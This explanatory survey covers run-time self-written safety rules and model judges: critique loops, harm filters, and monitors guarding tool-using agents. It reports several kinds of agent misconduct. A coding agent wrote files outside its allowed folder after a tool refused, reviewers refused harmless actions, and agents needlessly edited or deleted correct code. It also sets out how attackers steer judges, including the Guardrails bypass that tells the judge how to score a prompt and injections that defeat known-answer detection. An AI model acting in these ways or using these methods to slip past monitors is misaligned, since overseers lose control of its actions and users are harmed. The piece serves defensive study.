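# AI models that write their own safety rules at run time: how the schemes work, how attackers steer them, and what can check them

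## What it means for a model to write its own rules

Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, limit what those programs may write or do. They do this partly through training and partly through rules, which are instructions or lists of permissions that a developer writes before anyone uses the product. The same rules apply to every user. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried having a language model write the rule after a user's request arrives, to govern the response to that request. Depending on the scheme, the rule might be a critique of a draft answer, a safety principle, a paragraph of extra instructions, or a machine-readable list of the tools the model may use for that task.

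The *guarded model* is the model the rule is meant to constrain. The *rule author* is the model call that writes the rule. It may be the guarded model itself, another copy of it with different instructions, or a different model. The *enforcer* applies the rule. It can be program code that blocks a forbidden action, or only a model that is given the rule and asked to comply. A *self-written rule*, strictly speaking, is one written by the guarded model or a copy of it.

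*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. An "orchestrator" writes a plan and a *policy* (a set of rules about which actions the system may take), an "executor" proposes concrete actions, and a "policy enforcer" approves or blocks each one. A builder can use the same model for all three, although the paper's diagram shows them as separate boxes.

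### One inbox, one hostile email

A user asks an assistant with access to a mailbox to summarize the unread messages. Every conversation with this assistant opens with a *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions. The model can only produce text, so to open the mailbox it writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "list unread messages". The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agents roughly as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf.

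One of the unread messages comes from an attacker and contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to an outside address. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction that the user never gave, hidden in data the model reads. It can work because the system prompt, the user's request and the email all reach the model as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, but natural language has no grammar that would allow the same separation of commands from data.

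In a *jailbreak*, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt designed to make the model do what its safety rules forbid. The difference matters for self-written rules because a rule author that reads the user's request will see the entire jailbreak, but may never see the hostile email.

Suppose a rule author writes a policy for the inbox task that lets the assistant list and read messages but not send, forward or delete them. Whether the attacker can influence that policy depends on when the rule author writes it and what information it uses.

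- If the author sees only the user's one-sentence request, before the mailbox opens, the email has no route to it. The author also knows nothing about what is in the mailbox.
- The designer may add some background, such as the user's contacts or the subject lines of recent mail. Designers call this *trusted context*, information that they assume no attacker can alter. The attacker, however, wrote one of those subject lines.
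- If the author revises the policy as the task goes on, and reads tool results to do so, the whole email lands in front of it.
- The author may see none of the mail and only the guarded model's output: a draft summary, a proposed action, a stated reason for the action. But the guarded model has read the email and can carry its wording along.
- An author that studies records of finished tasks, so as to write rules for later ones, may meet Monday's email when it writes Thursday's policy.

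An assistant can work with all of these routes cut if it only has to write a summary. Narisetty and colleagues give a harder example, in which the user asks the assistant to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. The assistant can't do this unless a stranger's text can trigger an action. They call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area. They also note that the usual labels, which treat the system prompt and the user as trusted and everything else as untrusted, are wrong when someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request.

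### The circularity problem

A self-written rule helps only when the model writing it correctly judges a case that the guarded model would get wrong. If an assistant would have ignored a hostile email asking it to forward messages, a rule against forwarding adds nothing. If the email would have fooled the assistant, the rule helps only if the same email, or the same blind spot, doesn't also mislead the model writing the rule. When one model does both jobs, there is some reason to fear that it would be misled in both.

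Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of filters against jailbreaks, give the condition formally: an attack succeeds if and only if the filter allows the exchange and the model's response is harmful. Both have to fail. For a rule author in place of the filter, the probability of that is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(author fails, given that the model failed).

Suppose the guarded model gives in to 10% of all attacks, and the author writes an inadequate rule for 10% of all attacks. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the author also fails on 10% of the attacks that the model gives in to, so 1% of all attacks get through and the rules have stopped 90% of those that would have succeeded. If the author instead fails on 80% of the attacks that the model gives in to, 8% of all attacks get through and the rules have stopped only 20% of those that would have succeeded.

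The author's error rate is 10% in both versions, so testing the author alone cannot distinguish them. In the correlated version, most of the author's mistakes are on attacks that also fool the model. On the other 90% of attacks, which the model would have resisted unaided, the author errs only about 2% of the time. How strongly real models' errors are correlated has to be measured, and the section on independent checks covers this.

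The formula rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the enforcer applies a good rule once it exists, which a model acting as enforcer may not do. The second is that the rule can only remove permissions. If the author can also grant permissions that the default settings withheld, the user can end up worse off than with no author.

Attackers search for attempts that work, but researchers usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, on a fixed set of attempts. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that any guard built on a language model may correctly deny unauthorized access 99% of the time and still leave the remaining 1% open to exploitation. Simply making more attempts also helps attackers. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks with planted injections,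 where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defense. Narisetty and colleagues describe another team's adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses that work on or inside the model. Attack success rates for most of the twelve had been reported as close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate for earlier attacks is therefore weak evidence that a rule author will withstand an attacker who knows it is there.

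### Why build such a thing

The argument for writing rules at run time is that the permissions an agent needs change with each request. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and anyone can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 of a software project. The right policy would let the agent open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request, and it no longer fits when the user next asks for a summary of the issue.

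Fixed rules that try to cover every task in advance tend to be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a rule from CaMeL, an earlier defense, that lets an agent send money only if the recipient's identity came from the user. The rule is too strict when the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the payee's details are in the email and the agent therefore cannot pay. It is too loose when the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop. The agent may look up the price on the web, and a planted web page can inflate the payment because the rule doesn't limit where the amount comes from.

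Some policies cannot be completed in advance, even when the task is known. An agent investigating a crash, for example, may have to read one log file to find out which to open next. Xiang and colleagues conclude that realistic agents need policies that change as the agents work, and acknowledge that this lets outside data, possibly hostile, help shape the policy. They also point out that AgentDojo, the most popular test for these defenses, makes this need easy to miss. It gives agents ordinary office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injections planted in the data, and by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy midway.

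A second argument is that judging may be easier than answering. The inbox assistant has to make sense of whatever arrives in the mail, while a judge may only have to decide whether the user's request justifies a proposed change to the permission list. Xiang and colleagues would show the judge only a structured record and the proposed change, never the raw email. This different view and simpler question are meant to reduce the second factor in the formula, even if the judge and the assistant use the same underlying model. They argue that low-effort attacks should mostly fail and successful ones should take more effort, but they do not guarantee it. That seems a fair claim for their design, but it does not carry over to a scheme in which the judge reads the same text as the model it judges. Even there, the judge's question may be easier, since some experiments find that models recognize harm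 they would still produce.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would attack it from the inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. To be trustworthy, the monitor must meet three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, the system invokes it for every attempt, and it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

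Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell system of the time and found that its memory checks switched off whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the guard in their place because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. More generally, he held that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and verifiable.

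*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a rule in a model's prompt meets none of the three requirements: the model may not follow it, injected text in the same input can override it, and no one can verify how a neural network will respond to it. Program code outside the model can do better if it covers every way the agent can take an action. The paper tested three coding agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, whose file tool refused to write outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the command line to write the file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

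A model that acts as a guard is an intermediate case between prompt text and plain code. According to *Tether* (2026), many agents in production already have a second model review commands before they run. Li and colleagues observe that this reviewer is outside the agent but still reads text the agent controls, including, in OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own justification for the action. Their argument is that the reviewer is exposed to manipulation; they did not test whether one could be talked into approving something harmful.

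In Anderson's scheme, the monitor enforced a list that came from "an external authority", and his companion volume (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, treats authorization as a mechanism separate from the control of running programs. When a model writes the list, even a perfect monitor will enforce a bad one. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core functions carry machine-checked proofs and which the agent cannot reconfigure, but it still cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. By Anderson's principle about exempt programs, a model that writes the rules is part of the security apparatus, and it is neither small nor fully testable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this problem in terms of the *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly for any security claim to hold. When a language model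 predicts the policy, that base becomes probabilistic, and there is no precise specification against which to prove the policy right.

### Letting harm through, and blocking what is legitimate

A bad rule can cause two kinds of failure. An *integrity failure* allows a harmful action, such as forwarding the password-reset emails. An *availability failure* blocks a legitimate one, such as opening the inbox the assistant was supposed to summarize. In models that answer questions, an availability failure is usually called *over-refusal*.

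The joint-failure formula covers only integrity. Adding a rule lowers availability, because a legitimate action goes ahead only if both the model and the rule permit it. If each wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, independently of the other, the user loses almost 10%. Correlated errors damage integrity but help availability somewhat, because the model and the rule more often refuse the same requests.

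Designers can reduce wrongful refusals by letting more attacks through, or the reverse, but they can seldom avoid both. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only allow or block must err toward one or the other, because it can never fully determine what the user intended. Li and colleagues found that the model that reviews actions in Anthropic's Claude Code approved 14 of 15 harmless actions but refused one, on a test file, as "irreversible local destruction". Attackers can also cause such refusals deliberately. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a single injected episode leads a defense that learns its own rules to write one so broad that it blocks legitimate actions. The original protection against injections still works, so counting only successful attacks would not reveal the problem.

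### What to ask of each scheme

Who can steer the rule depends largely on what the rule author reads. In the inbox example, this ranges from the user's request alone to the attacker's full text.

How an attacker can get around a rule depends on what enforces it. If code enforces the rule, the attacker has to corrupt the rule or find an action that it permits. If a model enforces it, the attacker can get the model to ignore the rule without changing it.

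Rules that a model writes differ in how long they last. A critique of one answer is discarded with that answer, along with any mistake in it. Other rules persist, as in *AgentBouncer* (2026), which combines fixed and run-time rules for coding agents. A profile written in advance settles the routine requests that programs make to the operating system. A model decides the rest, and the system stores each decision until the run ends. The model can also extend a permission from one file to a parent folder and everything inside it. One mistaken approval early in the run can therefore open a whole folder for the rest of the run, without the model checking those files again.

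## A model judging its own input and output

The simplest rule a model can write for itself is a verdict on whether one answer is harmful. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter based on such verdicts. One instance of a model answers the user. A program then pastes the answer into a fixed question asking whether the text is harmful, and sends it to a second instance, the judge. The judge replies yes or no without seeing the user's prompt. The scheme needs no extra training, and the judge can be the same model that wrote the answer.

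The test covered two models of the time, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each. The harmful responses were produced with disguised requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. GPT-3.5 received the requests inside fictional or hypothetical scenarios, and Llama 2 had to continue a sentence that began as if it had already agreed. Each model, acting as judge, caught 49 of its own 50 harmful responses. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42% of its harmless responses, including one on how to open a spreadsheet, when the question about harm came before the response, but only 9% when the question came after.

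The paper says this cuts attack success to "virtually 0", which overstates the evidence. One miss in fifty is compatible with a true miss rate of around 10%, and the Llama 2 sample contained only responses that the researchers had hand-picked as explicitly harmful, presumably the easiest kind to recognize. The researchers also tried to include GCG, an attack that uses a model's internal gradients to find a string of characters that makes it comply, but could not get it to work. Every attack targeted the model writing the answer, and none was designed to influence the judge.

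Even without such attempts, the filter did worse in a later test. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) ran it against seven jailbreak methods on small versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. It lowered the average attack success rate from 74% to 25% on Gemma 2, from 67% to 29% on Qwen 2.5, and from 57% to 7% on Llama 3.1. But CodeAttack, which presents the harmful request as a programming task, still succeeded in 86% of attempts on Gemma 2 and 82% on Qwen 2.5. The filter also lowered Gemma 2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, from 69% to 50%, probably because the judge mistook harmless answers for harmful ones.

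### Recognizing harm and avoiding it

Asking a model to judge harmful text it has just written seems sensible only if judging is easier than answering. Ding and colleagues compared the two using 500 prompts from ReNeLLM, a jailbreak method that hides a harmful request in an innocent-looking task such as filling in a table. They gave each prompt to each model twice, once to classify and once to answer.

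| Model | Recognized the prompt as harmful | Answered safely | Failed to recognize the prompt, among those it answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 0.3% |

The last column follows from the paper's prompt-by-prompt breakdown. It is the second factor in the joint-failure formula, and it is fairly low for four of the five models, the exception being Llama 3.1 8B. As a judge, Llama missed 44% of the prompts that had succeeded against it and 24% of those that had not, so its two kinds of error overlap. It would still have caught more than half of the successful attacks.

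However, all 500 prompts were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmful would score 100% on this test. The drop in MMLU scores suggests that the judge does flag some harmless prompts. The recognition figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on what a usable judge would catch.

The reason for the gap is less certain. Ding and colleagues looked at the models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. Jailbreaks moved these toward the region occupied by harmless requests, and adding an instruction to classify the prompt moved them back. The researchers also deleted words from the prompts to see which ones most affected the output. The 15 most influential words covered 16% of the original harmful request when Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 were answering and 33% when they were judging. Both results fit the idea that the text a jailbreak wraps around a harmful request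 reduces the request's influence on the model, and that the instruction to judge increases it again. But the results are correlations and do not establish that this is the cause.

The paper's own defense, SAGE, combines the two jobs in a single call. Instructions placed before the user's text tell the model to look for harmful content and hidden tasks, then to refuse or answer accordingly. With SAGE, average attack success on the same three small models fell to 5%, 1% and 1%. When the researchers kept the instructions for analysis but removed those for responding, the success rate of two difficult jailbreaks on Gemma 2 rose from 0% to 87%. That number exaggerates the harm, because it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. GPT-4o rated the replies to one jailbreak 1.16 on average and the replies to the other 2.94, on a scale from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (extremely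 harmful), so some harmful content did get through. In *LLM Self Defense*, a program can turn the model's recognition of harm into a refusal, whereas SAGE relies on the model to act on its own analysis.

How well a model recognizes harm also depends on the question it receives. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sends the user's prompt to the judge and the guarded model at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait for one to finish before the other starts. The program holds back the answer until the judge outputs "No", meaning it found no problem. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal that cites the harmful part of the prompt. In three of the four configurations tested, more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no added delay.

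The researchers tried two ways of questioning the judge. In the first, they asked it directly to point out any part of the prompt that violates its safety policies. In the second, they asked it to summarize what the user really wants and then judge the summary. When GPT-4 both answered the prompts and judged them, the direct question reduced the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak from about 32% to 5%, while the share of ordinary prompts answered fell only from 97% to 95%.

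When GPT-3.5 simply answered a set of role-play jailbreaks written by people, it complied with 26% of them. When it judged the same prompts, it let 98% through with the direct question and 1.5% with the question about intent. The model weights and the jailbreak prompts were the same in each case, so a change in the wording of the judge's question can create, remove or reverse the advantage of judging over answering.

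### Attacks on the judge itself

An attacker who knows about the judge has a reason to attack it too. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this with GCG, the optimization method that Phute and colleagues had been unable to reproduce. They compared judges that read only the user's prompt, only the answer, or both. The results below are for Vicuna, a small open model, guarded by another instance of itself. Without a judge, the attack succeeded on 95 of 100 harmful requests.

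| What the judge reads | Success of an attack on the model alone | Highest success of an attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0% | 59% |
| The answer | 0% | 67% |
| The prompt and the answer | 3% | 49% |

When the judge reads the prompt, an attacker can include text meant for the judge. The attacker needs a single string, added to the end of the request, that makes the guarded model comply and the judge label the request safe. Such strings exist, but they are less effective at making the model comply than strings that only have to do that. The most successful one made Vicuna, the guarded model, comply with 61% of requests, down from 95%, and then got past the judge almost every time. In a similar test with Llama 2 guarding itself, the guarded model complied with 27% of requests and the judge caught none of them.

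Although attackers don't write the answer, they can manipulate a judge that reads only the answer by asking the guarded model to copy a string into it. Brown and colleagues did this with a string they had optimized against the judge, and the judge approved every harmful answer that Vicuna produced. When the judge could also read the prompt, the same attack succeeded only 21% of the time, perhaps because the judge could then see the harmful request.

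In all of these tests, the guarded system remained harder to attack than Vicuna alone. A more capable judge helped further. When GPT-4 judged Vicuna's prompts and answers, the most successful attack had a 10% success rate. The paper states that its attacks are not the strongest possible, so stronger ones could succeed more often than these figures show.

It is also unclear what the judges were detecting. The Vicuna and Llama judges rejected all 100 harmless requests that had a GCG string added, and GPT-4 rejected 68. Those rejections may be reasonable, because the strings had been optimized to make a model misbehave. But Vicuna also rejected 91 of the 100 when the string was GCG's unoptimized starting point. Part of its perfect score against the original attack may therefore come from rejecting strange-looking text. If so, an attack in ordinary readable text would be a harder test.

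### The bypass of OpenAI's Guardrails

On October 6, 2025, OpenAI released Guardrails, a framework that lets developers put checks around a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Some checks, such as a filter for web addresses, use no language model. The jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors use a judge model, which reads the material and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. The framework blocks the material if the score reaches a threshold. The recommended defaults were a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and a threshold of 0.7.

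Four days later, McCauley and Schulz (2025) published a way around both detectors in *Same Model, Different Hat*. They work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI. They started with an existing jailbreak that combined role-play with encoded text. The judge was 95% confident that it was a jailbreak, and the framework blocked it. They then surrounded the same jailbreak with text addressed to the judge that misinformed it about how to score the prompt. The judge scored this version 0.675, just below the threshold, and the guarded model produced the harmful instructions. When they lowered the threshold to 0.6, the framework blocked this version too.

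This attack only had to push the judge's score below the threshold, not make the judge mistake a jailbreak for an innocent question. A lower threshold would have stopped this prompt, but an attacker who can set the score can presumably set it lower still.

The second demonstration used a prompt injection. A user asked the model to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to send the user's secret to an outside address. The judge was again 95% confident that something was wrong, until the researchers added a few lines to the page for the judge to read. The framework then let the page through, and the model tried to send the secret. In the inbox example, the equivalent would be an email with one passage for the assistant and another for whatever checks the assistant's mail.

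McCauley and Schulz showed that the bypass was possible, but they gave no success rate over repeated attempts. They also used only the default judge, and a larger model might have resisted. Their employer has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need additional protection. Still, the bypass did work in their demonstrations, and it seems to take an attacker little extra effort. They added a readable template to a jailbreak that already worked, whereas Brown and colleagues had to optimize new strings for each judge.

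OpenAI had already warned of this weakness in *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a guide for developers. The guide said that LLM-based guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself" and that one injection might evade both the guardrail and the base call. It recommended combining them with fixed rules or more traditional machine-learning detectors. Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025), a news report on the bypass, mentioned that warning and included no comment from OpenAI.

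In January 2026, after the bypass, OpenAI's documentation page for the detector, *Jailbreak Detection*, still listed gpt-4.1-mini and 0.7 as the defaults. It described a judge that reads up to ten turns of the conversation to catch attacks that build up gradually. The judge can also explain each verdict in writing, but this is off by default to save time and money. Neither feature stops a user from addressing the judge, and reading more of the conversation gives the user more room to do so.

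The same page compares possible judges on 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless conversations, gpt-4.1 caught 100% of the jailbreaks, gpt-5 caught 99.7%, and the default, gpt-4.1-mini, caught 0%. At looser settings, the default can catch 90% of jailbreaks, and about 97% of the conversations it flags are jailbreaks. It is also faster, with a median of 1.5 seconds against 3 for gpt-4.1, so developers who accept the delay could have a considerably better judge. But the jailbreaks came from three existing collections, and the benchmark has no category for attacks written to change the judge's score, so its results don't show whether gpt-4.1 would have resisted HiddenLayer's text.

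The TypeScript version of OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* page adds that smaller models give noisier confidence scores and may need a higher threshold. A higher threshold may reduce false alarms, but it also makes attacks easier, because an attacker doesn't have to lower the score as much to avoid detection.

### How much of the weakness is inherent

McCauley and Schulz conclude that if a model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a judge built on a model is "inherently vulnerable" too. Part of this follows, because a judge that reads an attacker's text receives that text and the judge's own instructions as one stream, which is also what leaves the inbox assistant open to injection.

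*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in known-answer detection, which doesn't ask a model for an opinion. This method is meant to reveal injected instructions by using a detector model that is vulnerable to them. The detector receives an instruction to repeat a random secret string, followed by the untrusted data. If the string is missing from the output, the program concludes that something in the data has hijacked the model and discards the data.

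The secret, however, sits in the same prompt as the attacker's text. The researchers wrote injections that behave one way when the detection instruction is present and another way when it is absent. In front of the detector, the injected text gets the model to output the secret, so the data passes as clean. In front of the guarded model, it carries out the attack. The chance of missing an injection of this kind is

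P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is the probability that the detector ignores the injection and repeats the secret as told, and ε₂ is the probability that it obeys the injection. Ordinary injections slip through only in the first way, because a detector that obeys them outputs something else. Here, obeying also produces the secret.

DataSentinel is a version of the defense whose developers trained the detector to be even more easily hijacked. The training reduces ε₁ by raising ε₂. It improved detection of existing attacks by around 1% but made detection of the new ones up to 88% worse than in the untrained model. For six of the seven tasks that the attackers injected, the detector caught fewer than 13% of attempts, and the guarded models carried out the injected task in up to 88% of cases. The attackers knew the general form of the detection instruction but needed no access to either model's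 internals.

The detector was a small Mistral model, and it guarded GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. One input can therefore defeat both a judge and the model it guards, even if they have different developers and weights, as long as both read the attacker's text and can follow instructions in it. HiddenLayer's phrase "same model, different hat" describes only part of the problem.

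Sharing a model creates a separate risk even when nobody attacks the judge, because the judge may make the same errors as the agents it checks. *PlanFlip* (2026) injected natural-language instructions into the planning stage of multi-agent systems and tested two defenses that use the agents' underlying model, an output check and a self-critique. They detected the attacks well on some models but collapsed on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The paper attributes this to a bias that the agents and their judge share. The evidence is modest, with 20 trials for each combination, but it fits the overlap in errors that Ding and colleagues' figures show for Llama 3.1 8B. Judges built on a different model may avoid some of these shared errors, as discussed in the section on independent checks.

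A judge can be vulnerable and still stop many attacks, so "inherently" does not imply that a judge is always as weak as the model it guards. The experiments also contradict that stronger reading, because Brown and colleagues' attackers never did as well against a guarded Vicuna as against an unguarded one, even with strings made to attack the guarded model. However, the low figures in the last column of the ReNeLLM table come from attacks that ignored the judge. An attacker who writes for both models tries to raise those figures toward 100%.

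An attacker's success depends partly on what the judge reads, as the results for Vicuna showed. In a prompt injection attack, if the judge sees the user's request and a proposed tool call but not the web page or email, the attacker can influence it only through the contents of that call. HiddenLayer's second attack depended on the judge reading the page.

Training can also help or hurt a judge. DataSentinel's training made its detector easier to control. Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to classify unsafe text, did significantly worse on Brown and colleagues' attacks than Llama 3, the general-purpose model it was built on. But when Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to imitate GPT-4's judgments on about 39,000 prompts, it matched GPT-4's performance as a judge. They report that it also withstood adaptive jailbreaks and injections aimed at the judge. This suggests that trained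 judges are not all equally easy to steer, though the result covers only the attacks they tried.

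## Critique and revision against written principles

A yes-or-no verdict can only block an answer, but a model that also writes down what is wrong with its draft can use those notes to improve it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop of this kind built at Anthropic. People write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and the model uses them to criticize and rewrite its own answers.

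### The loop in Constitutional AI

The loop starts with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi.

1. The model writes a draft. In the example, it recommends a (made-up) hacking app.
2. A program adds a fixed instruction to the conversation, asking the model to identify ways in which its last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique: hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be against the law.
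3. The program adds a second fixed instruction, asking for a rewrite without the harmful content. The model now advises against the idea.
4. The program puts the rewrite in place of the draft and returns to the second step.

Each principle is a pair of such instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. The researchers wrote 16 of them, many nearly the same, and the program drew one at random for each round. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

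Anthropic used this loop to make training data. It ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then trained a new model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and those choices guided further training. The finished assistant answered users without writing a critique first, so a bad critique spoiled a few training examples among hundreds of thousands. In later systems that run the loop while a user waits, it can spoil the user's answer.

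People write the principles, but a principle such as "remove harmful content" doesn't identify what is wrong with a particular draft. The model does that in its critique, which is the self-written rule in this scheme. The model writes the critique after reading the user's entire prompt, including any jailbreak, and the revision follows the critique only if the model complies with it.

Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and later revisions made minor improvements. They also scored the answers with a preference model, a separate model trained on people's choices between answers. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell, though the researchers warn that high scores from such models are less reliable. Adding more principles to the constitution made no clear difference to harmlessness.

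The critiques sampled from the largest model were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The paper includes four rounds of critique and revision on a question about shoplifting. The first revision replaces the original advice with a warning that theft is illegal and a suggestion to try food banks. The second critique describes this response as perfect. The third is that the response should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggests that a child is asking. The last revision then drops the mention of the law.

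Even so, the revised answers were generally less harmful than the drafts. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse, but large models did almost as well. The human-written instruction to revise already tells the model to remove harmful content, and large models can apparently follow it without a critique, so much of their improvement may come from that instruction. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a model can ignore a mistaken critique and still improve its answer, the critique is weak evidence of why the answer changed.

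### Running the loop for live requests

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar loop while answering users. The model first answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, then scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, the model writes a critique and a revision in one further call. Otherwise the user gets the first answer.

The tests used two collections of prompts, with 500 prompts from each and a separate constitution for each collection. The researchers chose principles that the models' training was unlikely to have covered, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. A larger model, GPT-4.1, judged how often answers violated a principle.

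| Model | First collection, before and after | Second collection, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

The model had the same principles in front of it both times, so it evidently noticed some violations that it had failed to avoid. This resembles the gap between recognizing and avoiding harm in the jailbreak experiments, except that no attacker caused the model to forget the historical parallel. Bell and colleagues expect explicit reasoning about principles to help against attacks too, but leave testing this to future work.

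With the first constitution, GPT-4.1 mini used five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as it did for a single answer. A more thorough loop, adapted from an earlier method called Self-Refine, reduced its violations further, to 1.4%, but used 28 times as many tokens. With a third constitution, which asked only for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model almost always complied from the start, and the thorough loop raised violations from 0.27% to 0.53%. With numbers this small, the increase could be chance, but unnecessary revision is known to damage good answers, which is one reason *Reflect* scores the answer before revising it.

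Coding agents show the same problem more clearly. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested three Claude models on five correct code changes, with instructions to review and fix them and 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 edited the correct code in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents also had a separate checking program, which found nothing to report, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five code changes is a small sample, but the result suggests that asking a model to find and fix faults can itself lead it to change things that were fine. The critique instruction in *Constitutional AI* is likewise worded as if the draft has something wrong with it. Needless changes to a safety rule are an availability failure, because they can stop a system from doing legitimate work.

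The scoring step can also fail in the other direction. Bell and colleagues trained a model on answers that the loop had revised, and found that the loop could give worse results with this model than with the original. They suggest that the model had learned to mention the principles by name and copy the structure of compliant answers, so its scoring step passed answers that complied only on the surface.

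### Progressive self-reflection

A check can also run before the draft is finished. Phan, Li and Lei (2025) describe one such method, progressive self-reflection, in *Think Twice, Generate Once*. After every 32 tokens, a program inserts a sentence about checking whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, then compares the probabilities the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the program removes the inserted sentence and the model continues. Otherwise, the program deletes everything after the last point that passed the check, and either has the model generate again from there or substitutes a safe reply.

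Here the critique is only one word, and the constitution is only whatever the model associates with "harmful". But enforcement is stronger than in the other two loops, because ordinary code deletes the text and the model doesn't have to follow its own advice.

Phan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, with and without instruction training, and on Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates for the two smaller instruction-trained models, first without checks and then with checks that continue to the end of the answer.

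| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI (malicious openings that lead into a harmful answer) | 77% → 6% | 44% → 3% |
| AutoDAN (jailbreaks evolved by a genetic algorithm) | 73% → 0% | 27% → 1% |
| GCG (optimized strings) | 74% → 16% | 43% → 3% |
| ReNeLLM (requests hidden in innocent-looking tasks) | 80% → 24% | 47% → 10% |
| PAIR (another model keeps rewriting the prompt) | 29% → 18% | 37% → 20% |
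| CodeChameleon (requests disguised as encrypted code) | 96% → 61% | 93% → 30% |
| Language games | 89% → 46% | 96% → 85% |

On some attacks, a single check achieved much of the reduction that repeated checks did. It cut Llama's HEx-PHI rate to 11%, compared with 6% with checks throughout. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from 38% to 6% on the same test.

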